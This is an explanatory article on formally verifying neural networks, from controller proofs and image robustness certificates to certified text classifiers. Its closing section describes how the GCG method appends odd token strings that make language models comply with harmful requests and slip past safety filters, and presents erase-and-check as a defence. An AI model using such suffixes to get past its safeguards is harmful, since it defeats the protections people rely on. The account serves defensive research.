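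Both approaches assume that the equations of motion are correct. If wind can push the cart by up to 0.1 at each step, the cart is only guaranteed to end up within about 0.2 of the target. If the push can reach 0.6, the cart can go from 1 to 1.1 and leave the region that the proof covers. Verification cannot determine how strong the wind will be. Shields, which block an agent's unsafe actions, depend on a model of the environment in the same way.

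### What the tools could verify in 2026

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual comparison of tools for neural controllers. The 2026 edition included four tools and 12 benchmarks. The results below come from five of those benchmarks.

| System | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | keeps a safe distance for 5 seconds after the car in front slows | all four tools proved it |
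| Quadrotor drone | reaches a set height and stays there, over 5 seconds | two tools proved it, one gave no verdict |
| Airplane | stays within limits on position and angle for 2 seconds | three tools refuted it |
| Cart balancing a pole | is almost still at the centre after 8 seconds | one tool proved it for a smaller starting region |
| Spacecraft docking | obeys a speed limit that depends on distance, for 40 seconds | no tool settled it |

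The controllers have at most about a thousand neurons, and the starting regions are often small. In the cruise-control problem, the car's initial speed varies by less than 1 per cent. The proof for the balancing cart covers 40 per cent of the range in each of four dimensions, which is less than 3 per cent of the original starting region. That controller acts 50 times a second, so the bounds can loosen over many steps. For the spacecraft, simulations in the tool CORA looked stable, but the reachable set it computed grew too large to prove anything. Sasaki and colleagues report that the returning tools settled essentially the same problems as in 2025, though one became much faster.

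Some verdicts depended on the model of the environment. In one benchmark, a collision avoidance system tells a pilot to climb or descend but leaves the pilot some choice of acceleration. For an aircraft that starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second, two tools proved the system safe if the pilot always picks the middle option, but found violations if the pilot always picks the option that brings the aircraft closer together. In a pendulum benchmark, three tools modeled the controller as updating its command 20 times a second and proved the property. The fourth, immrax, modeled the updates as continuous and refuted it.

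### Questions to ask of a certificate

Anyone who relies on a certificate needs to know which weights, arithmetic, surrounding code, environment and number of steps it covers. The two analyses of the ACAS Xu prototype differ greatly in what they cover.

| Question | Head-on proof, 2017 | Closed-loop analysis, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Which weights? | 42 of the prototype's 45 networks | the prototype's full set of networks |
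| Which arithmetic? | real numbers in theory, rounded numbers in the verifier | rounded numbers, by running the networks |
| Which surrounding code? | none | switching between networks; the safety proofs also require rounded inputs |
| Which environment? | none beyond the input ranges | straight-flying intruder, perfect sensors, immediate turns |
| How many steps? | one | one-second steps over the whole encounter |

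Retraining a network, as the ACAS Xu team planned to do, changes its weights. The earlier proof doesn't cover the new weights, so someone has to run the verifier again.

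## Checking that the certified region matches what people mean

A proof can cover the right weights, arithmetic and number of steps but the wrong inputs. Local robustness is useful only if every input within the certified distance of a known example means the same as that example, and if the changes people worry about stay within that distance. Both assumptions are safe when the input is a measurement with a known error. If a sensor is accurate to within 1 per cent, a range of about 1 per cent around the reading contains the true value, but no comparable range is known for pixels or words.

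### How much the certified regions cover

MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, with brightness values from 0 to 1. Suppose a verifier proved robustness around every one of them for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. Each region is a box with sides of at most 0.2, so the share of the cube of possible inputs that they fill is at most

$$60{,}000\times0.2^{784}\approx10^{-543}.$$

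Larger boxes don't solve the problem. To fill the cube, 60,000 boxes would need sides averaging about 0.986, which would let nearly every pixel vary almost from black to white.

Volume is the wrong measure, however, because most of the cube is noise. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) picture natural images as a thin surface inside the cube. A handwritten digit is mostly black background. If we count an image as a possible digit only when at least 600 of its pixels are darker than 0.1, all possible digits together fill less than $10^{-415}$ of the cube, so a verifier that covered all of them and nothing else would score almost zero by volume. A verifier could score almost 100 per cent by covering only noise.

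A better measure is the share of inputs met in use that the certified region covers. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, report that regions around MNIST's training images covered none of its test images. For example, the training image nearest to one test image of a 1 has an altered version, only 0.2 away from it, that the network classifies as an 8. The test image is farther away than that, so a box around the training image can't reach it without also including the misclassified image. Regions based on patterns of activity inside the network covered up to 84 per cent of the test images.

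To measure coverage for a deployed system, one can draw inputs at random from its logs and count how many fall in a certified region. If all 300 of 300 do, one can be 95 per cent confident that at least 99 per cent of such inputs do. That estimate fails if the source of the inputs changes or an attacker chooses them. In a separate note in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), co-author Ian Goodfellow argues that the volume of errors is usually irrelevant. He cares about how often errors occur in ordinary use and, for security, about how easy they are to find, among other things. One simple attack tries a single altered version of each image, a set with zero volume, and still causes errors in most undefended networks.

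### Regions that are too large

The toy network's alarm stays silent everywhere within 0.5 of the origin. Suppose an input is dangerous whenever $x_1$ is above 0.3, whatever $x_2$ is. The input (0.4, 0) is then dangerous, but the robustness proof guarantees that the alarm will not sound there. A radius of 0.3 would exclude the dangerous inputs, but also the harmless input (0.1, 1), where the alarm sounds needlessly. Any radius that includes (0.1, 1) also includes (0.4, 0), which is closer to the origin.

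Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that this happens with real certificates. They tried to turn MNIST images into different digits without changing any pixel by more than a fixed amount. Their program searched the dataset for the closest image of another digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it as a guide. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and original digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70 per cent of them agreed on a new digit.

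| Largest change per pixel | Made by | People saw a different digit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | program | 21% |
| 0.3 | hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | program | 37% |
| 0.4 | hand | 88% |

People rarely disagreed about the originals: all of them gave the same label to 98 of 100 unaltered images.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87 per cent at radius 0.4. On the 100 images altered by the program, it gave the original label 96 per cent of the time but matched the people's label only 63 per cent of the time. On the images altered by hand, it matched their label 12 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing among ten digits. The proof was correct, but the network often gave the original label after the digit had changed, for example answering "3" for a picture that had become a 5.

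Training for robustness seems to make this worse. On the images that people relabelled at radius 0.3, an ordinary network gave the new label a third of the time, and a network trained to resist changes of that size never did. This comparison used only about 20 images, but the other robust networks tested also did worse than the ordinary one.

Let $\varepsilon^*$ be the size of the smallest change that gives an image a new meaning. Tramèr and colleagues show that a network robust beyond $\varepsilon^*$ must misclassify some changed images, while a network robust only up to $\varepsilon^*$ can still react to larger changes that leave the meaning the same. A distance measure that always placed images with the same meaning closer together than images with different meanings would avoid both problems. But anyone who had such a measure could classify any new image perfectly by copying the label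 of the nearest known example, so finding the measure is as hard as solving the original task.

So far this is mainly a problem for simple images, where networks can be robust to large changes. Tramèr and colleagues replace a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, which takes a change of Euclidean length 19, while the largest radius in the 2019 smoothing results was 3. Small objects are more vulnerable, since a change of length 3 can turn three pixels from black to white, which may be enough to erase a distant aircraft.

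To check whether a region is too large, a tester has to search it for images whose meaning has changed. The tester can do this as in the MNIST experiment, by altering a certified image towards the nearest image of another class, as far as the radius allows, and asking people what they see. Random samples are not enough, because the goldfinch is still recognizable after random noise of length 19 is added.

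### Regions that leave out ordinary changes

People barely notice when a picture shifts sideways by one pixel, but at a sharp edge the shift can turn black pixels white, the largest change a pixel can undergo. Brightening a picture can also produce a large numerical change. Adding 0.1 to each of the 150,528 values in a photograph moves it a Euclidean distance of about 39, thirteen times the largest radius above.

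Networks often fail on such changes. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) reports that random brightness changes of up to 40 per cent cut an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4 to 21.8 per cent. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) notes that a classifier trained on sunny pictures may also struggle in rain.

Backgrounds are another weak point. Gilmer and colleagues tested an MNIST network that was then the best at resisting changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. They could fool it on every image by changing only background pixels by any amount. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle typically fooled it within about six attempts, and required no knowledge of how the network worked. These changes were larger than 0.3, so they don't contradict the network's claimed robustness, but a person would still have read the digits correctly.

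Engineers can easily test whether the certified region covers the changes they expect in use. They can list those changes, apply them to recorded inputs, and calculate whether the results lie inside the region.

### Attackers who are not bound by a distance

An attacker usually cares about getting a result, and a small change to the input is only one way to get it. Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what limits them.

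| What the attacker must do | Example |
|---|---|
| Make a change nobody can detect | they found no convincing real case |
| Keep the content | crop an illegal stream of a boxing match so that a copyright filter misses it |
| Avoid looking suspicious | wear a disguise that gets past both a face-recognition camera and the guards |
| Include certain content | design a spam image from scratch around an advertisement |
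| Nothing in particular | unlock a stolen phone by showing its camera anything that works |

Only the first row of the table resembles the attacker in a robustness certificate. Many papers describe an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues argue that it would be much easier to knock the sign down or cover it with a bag. A car has to cope with a missing sign anyway, because wind can blow signs over.

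An attacker can also submit unaltered inputs until the system makes a mistake. Certification sometimes makes this easier, because networks with larger certified radii often make more mistakes on unaltered inputs, as the smoothed classifiers from 2019 did.

According to Gilmer and colleagues, the researchers who introduced the small-distance test intended it as a toy problem. It let them assume that images near a labelled one had the same label. They hoped that solutions would carry over to other problems, but by 2018 this had largely not happened. Anyone who wants a security guarantee should first find the attacker's easiest route to the goal and check whether it stays inside the certified region.

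### Certificates for rotations, camera movement and weather

Researchers have responded by certifying changes that people recognise. A rotation alters most of the pixels, but all the alterations depend on one number, the angle. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe Super-DeepG, a tool from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA that works in four steps:

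1. Rotate the image by several angles within a small interval, such as one degree, and record the value of every pixel.
2. For each pixel, fit one straight line below the recorded values and another above them.
3. Move the lines apart to allow for the angles between samples.
4. Give the lines to a verifier such as CROWN, which bounds the network's scores.

The third step uses a Lipschitz bound. Suppose the gap between a pixel's value and its line changes by at most 0.05 per degree, and the samples are 0.1 degrees apart. Every angle is then within 0.05 degrees of a sample, so moving the line by $0.05\times0.05=0.0025$ is enough to cover the angles between samples. The tool repeats this for each interval. On MNIST, for rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, it certified 98 per cent of images using sixty intervals of one degree and 86 per cent using ten intervals of six degrees.

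Li and colleagues instead use smoothing, taking a majority vote over random brightness levels to certify a range of brightness. This works because two brightness changes in a row are equivalent to one combined change. Rotations are harder because each one blends neighbouring pixels, so two in a row do not give exactly the same picture as a single larger one. For rotations, they sample many angles and bound the error between them.

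| Images | Rotation in either direction | Correct and certified | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | up to 30° | 98% | certain |
| CIFAR-10 | up to 10° | 65% | certain |
| TinyImageNet | up to 5° | 18% | certain |
| ImageNet | up to 30° | 30.4% | holds with a stated probability |

The first three rows come from Super-DeepG, with 100 images each, and the last comes from smoothing. Super-DeepG certified every MNIST image that the network had labelled correctly, taking 0.4 seconds per image. Its TinyImageNet classifier had no special training for rotations, which probably explains part of the low figure.

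Camera movement is closer to what a vehicle or robot encounters. Durand and colleagues calculate how a flat surface, such as a traffic sign or a runway, changes in the picture when the camera moves or turns, then bound each pixel in a similar way. On benchmarks from the verification competition, they found that some networks were systematically weak against such movements. A classifier that detects whether a runway is visible was also vulnerable. The method assumes a mostly flat scene in which nothing blocks the view, and it has to fill in the parts of the new picture that were outside the original frame.

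No simple formula describes how snow changes an image, so *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes defining the input region with a generative model, a second network that produces altered images. The certificate then covers whatever images the generative model produces, whether or not they look like real snow. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists a benchmark of this kind, called "real-world distribution shifts". The only shift in the benchmark is a slant applied to MNIST digits, which does have a simple formula and which Super-DeepG can certify directly.

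The most ambitious version describes the change in words. Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, study classifiers that turn images and captions into vectors of length 1 and choose the label whose caption vector is closest to the image's. To make a picture of a gyoza, a Japanese dumpling, "more triangular", they turn its vector by an angle $\varphi$ in the plane of two captions, one with the word "triangular" and one without. The difference between the scores of any two labels then has the form

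$$A\cos\varphi+B\sin\varphi+C,$$

so they can solve exactly for the angles where the answer changes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the label stays "gyoza" up to 0.77 and then becomes "samosa".

This proof covers a path through the network's own vectors, and the points on that path may not correspond to any images. Yang and colleagues assume that closeness to a caption's vector measures how strongly an image has the property the caption describes. If the network represents "triangular" incorrectly, the certificate applies to that incorrect representation. Their experiments on examples suggest that the vectors usually move in the intended direction, but this is not part of the proof.

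An engineer can test any of these regions by photographing the same sign from a slightly different position, or the same road in snow, and checking whether the new picture lies inside the region. If it doesn't, the certificate does not cover that change.

### Certificates for wrong answers

A classifier can give the wrong label throughout a region even when the region is perfectly chosen. Certified accuracy excludes such cases because testers know the right labels, but nobody knows them for the inputs a deployed system receives. The system can still calculate a distance within which its answer does not change. Cullen and colleagues argue that researchers often misdescribe this as the distance to the nearest attack. If an attacker has already altered the input, the nearest different class may be the correct one.

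In the toy network, suppose the alarm is correctly silent at (0.45, 0) and an attacker adds 0.3 to the first input. The alarm then sounds at (0.75, 0), and this false alarm has a certified radius of 0.25.

Cullen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a classifier gives the same answer to every input, always with an expected vote of 0.75. With $\sigma=0.5$, the smoothing formula gives every input a certified radius of about 0.34, but with ten equally common classes the classifier is right only 10 per cent of the time. They conclude that the only reliable, actionable information a certification method may currently provide is that an input has no certificate.

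That conclusion seems too strong when the attacker's limit is known. Suppose nobody can move the toy network's input by more than 0.2. An input that arrives with a certified radius of 0.25 must then get the same answer as the original, because the original lies within that radius. Tampering therefore did not change the answer, and ordinary accuracy tests indicate how often the answer is right without tampering. Cullen and colleagues accept that the answer stays constant under this condition. Their criticism is more convincing for photographs, where an attacker can rotate the picture or change its background.

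The limit also has to use the same measure of distance as the certificate. An attacker who can change each of a photograph's 150,528 values by one step out of 255 can move the photograph outside a Euclidean radius of 1. Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search, and recommend restricting access to the certificates.

Unlike testing, a certificate covers every attack within a stated limit, including those nobody has invented yet. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than their inventors had reported. A correct certificate cannot fail in this way for attacks within its radius. Cullen and colleagues agree that certification can improve security, but they fear that the word "guarantee" will lead people to neglect other protections. That risk is particularly high for text, where replacing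 one word with a supposed synonym can change what a sentence means.

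## Certifying text classifiers against word substitutions

Researchers who certify text classifiers usually start by listing, for each word, the words allowed to replace it. This list is called the word's substitution set. For "good" in a film review, it might contain "great" and "fine". The specification requires the classifier to give a text the same label after any combination of these substitutions.

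Testing every version is impractical even for a short text. A sentence of 20 words with five substitutes each has $6^{20}$ versions, or about $3.7\times10^{15}$, because each word can also stay as it is. A program that tested a million versions a second would need about 116 years. However, a person can read all 100 substitutes in an afternoon and strike out the bad ones, which nobody can do with a box of pixel values.

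### Boxes around word vectors

A classifier turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers learned so that related words get similar lists. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose "good" is (1.0, 0.2), "great" is (1.4, 0.1) and "fine" is (0.6, 0.5). In the smallest box containing all three, the first number ranges from 0.6 to 1.4 and the second from 0.1 to 0.5.

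Suppose the classifier adds $x_1+2x_2$ for this word to its score for the review. The three words contribute 1.4, 1.6 and 1.6, but interval bounds give a minimum of 0.8, at the corner (0.6, 0.1), where there is no word. If the rest of the review contributes −1 and a positive label needs a total above 0, every real version of the review scores at least 0.4 and is labeled positive. The interval lower bound on the total is −0.2, so the verifier returns no verdict.

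If a classifier only added up word scores like this, intervals would be unnecessary. One could find the worst substitute for each word separately, which takes 120 evaluations for the 20-word sentence. Real classifiers combine words in later layers, so the worst substitute for one word depends on the others.

Robin Jia and colleagues applied interval bounds to substitution sets in 2019, as did Huang and colleagues. Huang's group started from the convex hull of the points, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. In the example this is a triangle, and $x_1+2x_2$ is smallest at one of its corners, so the bound is exactly 1.4. Both groups also trained their networks to have tight bounds.

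Shi and colleagues published a method in 2020 that bounds the attention layers of transformers. Its input region covers all vectors within a small distance of each word's vector instead of a set of substitute words, so the region around "good" may contain no other word.

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, survey this early work. The sizes below are orders of magnitude from their survey.

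| Method | Years | Network size | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 2019–2023 | 100 thousand parameters | certain |
| Tighter bounds for transformers | 2020–2021 | 1 million | certain |
| Smoothing | 2020–2023 | 100 thousand to 1 billion | holds with a stated probability |

Most of these tests used film reviews, product reviews or news articles. Casadio and colleagues found only one earlier group that had used a safety-related dataset, a collection of toxic comments.

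In 2020, Welbl and colleagues verified a property that guards against the opposite fault, reacting too little to the input. The property is that the classifier never becomes more confident when words are deleted. A classifier that ignores most of its input may violate this property even though it can pass every substitution test.

### Votes over altered texts

Smoothing also works for text if the noise consists of word changes. SAFER (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) classifies copies of a text with randomly chosen substitutes for its words, then takes a majority vote. Suppose it replaces each word with one chosen at random from a list of six, and the lists for "good" and "fine" have five words in common. Swapping "good" for "fine" then changes only one of the six possible replacements, so it can change any label's share of the vote by at most 1/6.

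If the two lists are identical, the swap changes nothing. A designer could sort the vocabulary into fixed groups and replace every word with one representative of its group. All $3.7\times10^{15}$ versions of the sentence would then become the same text, and running the classifier once would certify the label for all of them. But near-synonyms form chains. "Fine" is close to "good", "good" to "great" and "great" to "superb", so if every linked pair shares a group, the classifier can't distinguish a lukewarm review from an enthusiastic one.

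RanMASK, which Zeng and colleagues published in 2021, hides words instead of replacing them. It keeps $s$ of the $n$ words at random, puts a blank in place of the others, and takes a vote over many such texts. If an attacker replaces $d$ words, the classifier notices only when at least one of them is among the words kept. The probability of this is

$$\Delta=1-\binom{n-d}{s}\Big/\binom{n}{s},$$

so no label's share of the vote can change by more than $\Delta$. With two labels, the result is certified if the winner's share is above $1/2+\Delta$. The table applies this to a 20-word text where the winner has 90 per cent of the vote.

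| Words kept | Largest change in the vote from one replaced word | Replaced words certified |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0 |

Certifying four word substitutions requires classifying a sentence from only two of its words, and few classifiers would get 90 per cent of the vote from so little text.

RanMASK's certificate also doesn't use substitution sets, so it covers any replacement in any $d$ positions, including "good" to "bad" and "5 mg" to "500 mg". A certificate for one change to the review "The film was good" would prove that "The film was bad" gets the same label. The classifier would then be robust to a change that should alter its output, like the image classifier that still outputs "3" after the digit has become a 5.

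### CluCERT and large language models

Smoothing needs only a model's answers, so it can be applied to commercial language models whose weights are secret. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, do this with ChatGPT-3.5 in four steps:

1. A language model ranks the words of the input by importance, and the system keeps a fixed number of them.
2. The system picks positions at random and replaces the words there with substitutes from WordNet, a database of related words, or with words that have similar vectors. It makes 1,000 altered texts in this way.
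3. It turns the altered texts into vectors, groups similar ones together and discards all but the largest group.
4. ChatGPT-3.5 answers each remaining text, and the most common answer wins.

The certified radius is the number of words that can be replaced without changing the winning class. The table gives its average over 2,000 inputs per dataset. SelfDenoise is an earlier method that uses a language model to fill in the blanks. Wang and colleagues ran both older methods with their own shortening step.

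| Dataset | Task | RanMASK | SelfDenoise | CluCERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | whether a sentence from a film review is positive | 1.24 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| AG News | topic of a news article | 2.78 | 3.08 | 3.51 |
| GSM8K | answer to a school maths problem | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.16 |

The radii vary widely. On the maths problems the standard deviation is slightly larger than the average, so many problems probably have a radius of 0. The grouping step accounts for only 0.07 to 0.13 of the averages. CluCERT is about 6.8 times faster than SelfDenoise because it doesn't use a language model to generate substitutes, but certifying one sentence can still take up to 1,000 queries. Wang and colleagues accept a 5 per cent chance of error, compared with 0.1 per cent in the 2019 work on photographs.

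The maths results give a reason to doubt the certificates. Wang and colleagues define the radius over all replacements, not only synonyms. If a problem says that Tom buys 5 apples at 2 dollars each, a radius of 1 means that the system still answers 10 dollars when the 5 becomes a 7. So for any problem where a number matters, a positive radius implies that either the system gets the altered problem wrong or the certificate is false.

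A certificate could be false because the proof assumes that two texts lead to the same altered text whenever all the words in which they differ have been replaced. That is true when the replacement is a blank. But a WordNet substitute depends on the word it replaces, so "dull" and "good" have different sets of substitutes, and the proof does not seem to cover this.

The radius also depends on an approximation. Wang and colleagues multiply $\Delta$ by a factor $\gamma$, the worst-case probability that the answer changes when a changed word is among those kept. They cannot measure this factor, so they substitute the winner's share of the vote, assuming that two events are roughly independent. In a 20-word text with 4 words kept and a winner with 80 per cent of the vote, the safe value $\gamma=1$ certifies one change, while their approximation, $\gamma=0.8$, certifies two.

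The radius applies to the shortened input. An attacker who changes a word in the original might also change which words the language model rates as important, and the certificate doesn't account for this.

CluCERT may still be a useful defence. On Vicuna, a smaller open model, it classified 91 per cent of unaltered SST-2 sentences correctly. The attack program TextBugger succeeded against it 41 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent against RanMASK. These attack results cover only TextBugger and give no guarantee against other attacks.

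### Random typos instead of chosen words

Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, certify a weaker property with less computation. They study three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on classification tasks where the first token of the answer gives the label. The prompts contain random formatting changes or typos rather than worst-case changes chosen by an attacker.

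Random changes have two effects on a model's score for a label. They shift it on average, by at most $C$ say, and scatter it around that average with variance at most $V$. For $m$ prompts and a permitted failure probability $\varphi$, the score stays within

$$C+\sqrt{\frac{Vm}{\varphi}}$$

of its original value on all of them. This follows from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far from its average. With one prompt, $C=0.3$, $V=0.04$ and $\varphi=0.05$, the limit is about 1.19. If typos lower the score by 0.3 on every prompt, adding 0.3 back reduces the limit to 0.89. Zhou and colleagues make such corrections inside the model, so a user doesn't need hundreds of runs for each prompt.

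This guarantee suits a company whose customers make typing mistakes. It does not protect against someone who tries a thousand misspellings and sends one that works, because a failure probability of 5 per cent still allows many misspellings that work.

### The embedding gap

One difficulty in certifying whole sentences is that most points in a space of sentence vectors correspond to no sentence. Images don't pose this problem, because every point in a box of pixel values is an image, even if it looks like noise. Casadio and colleagues call this problem the embedding gap, a term they also use for other mismatches between vectors and meanings, such as when two sentences with different meanings get similar vectors.

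The two datasets represent tasks that a chatbot's operator might want a guarantee for. One has 6,800 sentences, half of which ask, or may be asking, whether the speaker is talking to a machine. Some proposed laws would require a chatbot to answer such questions truthfully. The other has 2,917 questions, about half of them medical. A chatbot might have to recognise the medical ones to avoid giving medical advice.

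A language model called Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into a vector, and a small network classifies the vector. The verifier checks only this small network, which has 30 inputs and about 4,200 parameters. It proves that every vector in a box gets the same label, but it doesn't prove which sentences have vectors in the box.

Casadio and colleagues therefore measured this separately by generating altered versions of the sentences, with changes such as typos, repeated words and different word order, and counting how many fell inside the boxes. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for identity questions and the second for medical ones. The verifier was ERAN, which is sound but incomplete.

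| Region | Boxes proved | Altered sentences inside a box |
|---|---|---|
| Cube around each sentence, ±0.005 | 88.7% / 97.9% | 1.95% / 0.09% |
| Cube around each sentence, ±0.05 | 0% / 5.0% | 38.5% / 28.5% |
| Box around each sentence and its altered versions | 1.8% / 50.1% | 47.7% / 28.7% |
| One box around the whole class, trimmed | 0% / 0% | 50.9% / 37.1% |

The smallest cubes have the best verification results, but they are almost useless because they contain so few altered sentences (10 of 11,209 for medical questions). Boxes drawn around the altered sentences do better because they are wide only in the directions in which rewording moves a sentence's vector. The medical boxes have about 200 times the volume of the ±0.05 cubes on average, yet ERAN verified ten times as many of the boxes as of the cubes.

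Training on these boxes and switching to Marabou, a complete verifier, raised the share of proved boxes to 45 per cent for identity questions and 82 per cent for medical ones. Ordinary accuracy fell slightly, from 93.6 to 92.4 per cent for identity questions and from 94.5 to 93.5 per cent for medical ones.

The right-hand column of the table counts sentences in all the boxes, proved or not, so 47.7 per cent is not the share of altered sentences with a guarantee. A second experiment counted only sentences in proved boxes, and the shares were 21.7 per cent for identity questions and 70.6 per cent for medical ones. But those sentences seem to be the same ones Casadio and colleagues used to build the boxes, which would explain why the percentages are so close to the shares of boxes proved, 21.9 and 73.5 per cent. Neither experiment shows how many new paraphrases written by people have a guarantee.

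Casadio and colleagues also measured what they call the embedding error, the share of boxes containing at least one sentence that doesn't belong there. It was at most 3 boxes in 3,400 for identity questions and zero for medical ones. One misplaced sentence was "You a chump", an altered version of "Are you a chump?", which is an insult, not a question about identity.

They propose that every paper on verified text classifiers report how the regions were built, their volumes, how many altered sentences they contain, and the embedding error, along with the share of regions proved. This is a sensible minimum, since without the right-hand column of the table, the first row would look like a great success.

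### The safeNLP benchmark

The work also led to safeNLP, the first language benchmark in the annual verification competition. Its networks are small sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs. SobolBox did badly on them in 2025, while α,β-CROWN settled every problem. Kaulen and colleagues list safeNLP among the benchmarks that several smaller tools also entered.

For networks this small, interpreting the answer is now harder than calculating it. A counterexample in safeNLP is a list of 30 numbers, and nobody can reliably turn such a list back into a sentence. Some of the properties that α,β-CROWN refuted may fail only at points that no sentence maps to. The embedding gap can therefore make a classifier look worse than it is, as well as better.

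### Whether altered texts keep their meaning

All these specifications assume that a substitution leaves the correct label unchanged. Casadio and colleagues tested this assumption by asking two people to compare 290 altered sentences with the originals. Simple rules produced some of the alterations, and the chatbot Vicuna produced the others by rephrasing.

| Alterations | First person: label still right | Second person: label still right |
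|---|---|---|
| Identity dataset, by rule | 88% | 85% |
| Identity dataset, by Vicuna | 78% | 70% |
| Medical dataset, by rule | 90% | 98% |
| Medical dataset, by Vicuna | 88% | 74% |

The two people often disagreed about which sentences had kept their label, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but both marked at least a fifth of Vicuna's rewordings in the identity dataset as having the wrong label. Vicuna turned "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" into "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks about identity. It also turned "How long will I be contagious?" into "How many years will I be contagious?" The two people disagreed even more about grammar, partly because only one counted spelling mistakes as errors.

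These mistakes matter because the altered sentences determine the box. If a rewording no longer asks about identity, a proof for the box containing it guarantees that the classifier will still treat it as a question about identity. The embedding error does not count such rewordings, because Casadio and colleagues calculated it from altered versions of sentences that originally belonged to the other class.

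They tried to remove bad rewordings automatically by requiring the reworded sentence's vector to point in roughly the same direction as the original's. For identity questions, 99 per cent of the sentences altered by word-level rules passed. One of the six rules adds or removes a negation, so the filter must have let nearly all the negated sentences through. This did little harm for identity questions, since "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?" still asks about identity.

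The same change would be serious in other tasks. Casadio and colleagues did not use negation on the medical questions because it turns "pain when straightening knee" into "no pain when straightening knee". A classifier that only recognises medical topics should give both the same label, but one that decides who needs a doctor should label them differently. The substitution sets therefore have to be chosen for the task and can't be taken from a general thesaurus.

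Checking the words one at a time also misses some errors. Vicuna rephrased "What are your chances of dying in your sleep?" as a question about "kicking the bucket while snoozing". Each replacement is defensible, but a worried patient would no longer write the result. In a subtler case from Wang and colleagues, replacing "thoughtful" with "polite" in a comment on an airline's response to delays changes a language model's verdict. They treat this as a mistake by the model, but a passenger who calls the response polite rather than thoughtful may well be less satisfied.

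Word certificates work best where the substitutes are interchangeable. Paracetamol and acetaminophen are two names for the same drug, so a classifier that detects dangerous drug combinations should treat them alike in every sentence. A pharmacist could check a list of such names, and interval bounds could then prove that swapping them never changes the label. The list would leave out doses and the word "not", so a certified classifier could still respond to changes in them.

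Casadio and colleagues want to place verified classifiers in front of a chatbot to send sensitive questions to a tightly controlled system instead. Boxes built from good paraphrases could help honest users who phrase a question in an unexpected way. But someone trying to get past the classifier can go beyond paraphrases by adding whole sentences to the question or writing a different one.

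## Certifying a language model's safety filter against adversarial prompts

Someone who wants a language model to answer a harmful request can add any text that helps, and the text doesn't have to look natural because nobody reads the prompt before the model does. In 2023 researchers published Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a program that searches for strings of odd-looking tokens that make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. The same method works against a safety filter, a classifier that judges whether a prompt or an answer is harmful and blocks it if so. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) trained a filter that flagged every harmful request in their test set, but it flagged none of them after an adapted version of GCG added 20 tokens to each.

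The defender wants an upper limit on how often tampering can get a harmful request past the filter. Nobody has a formal definition of a harmful request, so the certificate takes the filter's verdict on the clean request, before any tampering, as given. It then provides an upper limit on how often a stated kind of tampering can change that verdict from "harmful" to "safe".

Kumar and colleagues are concerned only with attacks that make harmful prompts look safe, because they see little reason for users to make their own safe prompts look harmful. It is less clear that this reasoning holds when a model reads web pages or emails, because a stranger could add text to a safe page to get it blocked.

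### Erase-and-check

The procedure that Kumar and colleagues propose is called erase-and-check. For text added at the end of a prompt, it works as follows:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again, then erase the last two, and so on up to a maximum of $d$ tokens.
3. Block the prompt if the filter flags any of these texts.

Suppose the filter flags "How do burglars open a locked door?" and an attacker adds three gibberish tokens that make the whole text look safe to the filter. After the procedure erases those three tokens, the original question is left, and the filter flags it. The defender doesn't need to know how many tokens the attacker added, as long as there are no more than $d$.

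To state this as a theorem, let $H(P)$ be 1 if the filter flags the prompt $P$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $EC$ be the same for erase-and-check. For every added text $s$ of at most $d$ tokens,

$$EC(P+s)\ \ge\ H(P).$$

The proof takes one line: erasing the tokens of $s$ from $P+s$ leaves $P$, so the procedure runs the filter on $P$ itself.

The detection rate under attack is therefore at least the filter's ordinary detection rate on clean requests, which can be measured without any attacks. Kumar and colleagues measured it on AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests. Meta's language model Llama 2, instructed to act as a filter, flagged 92 per cent of them. A fine-tuned version of DistilBERT, a much smaller model, flagged all 120 requests in its test set, but with a sample that size its true miss rate could still be about 2.5 per cent. DistilBERT was also trained on other AdvBench requests,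 so its score may not hold for different kinds of requests.

Both rates hold for every suffix of up to $d$ tokens, including those no attack program has found yet. The DistilBERT filter's detection rate on its test set therefore rises from zero under a known attack to 100 per cent under any such suffix.

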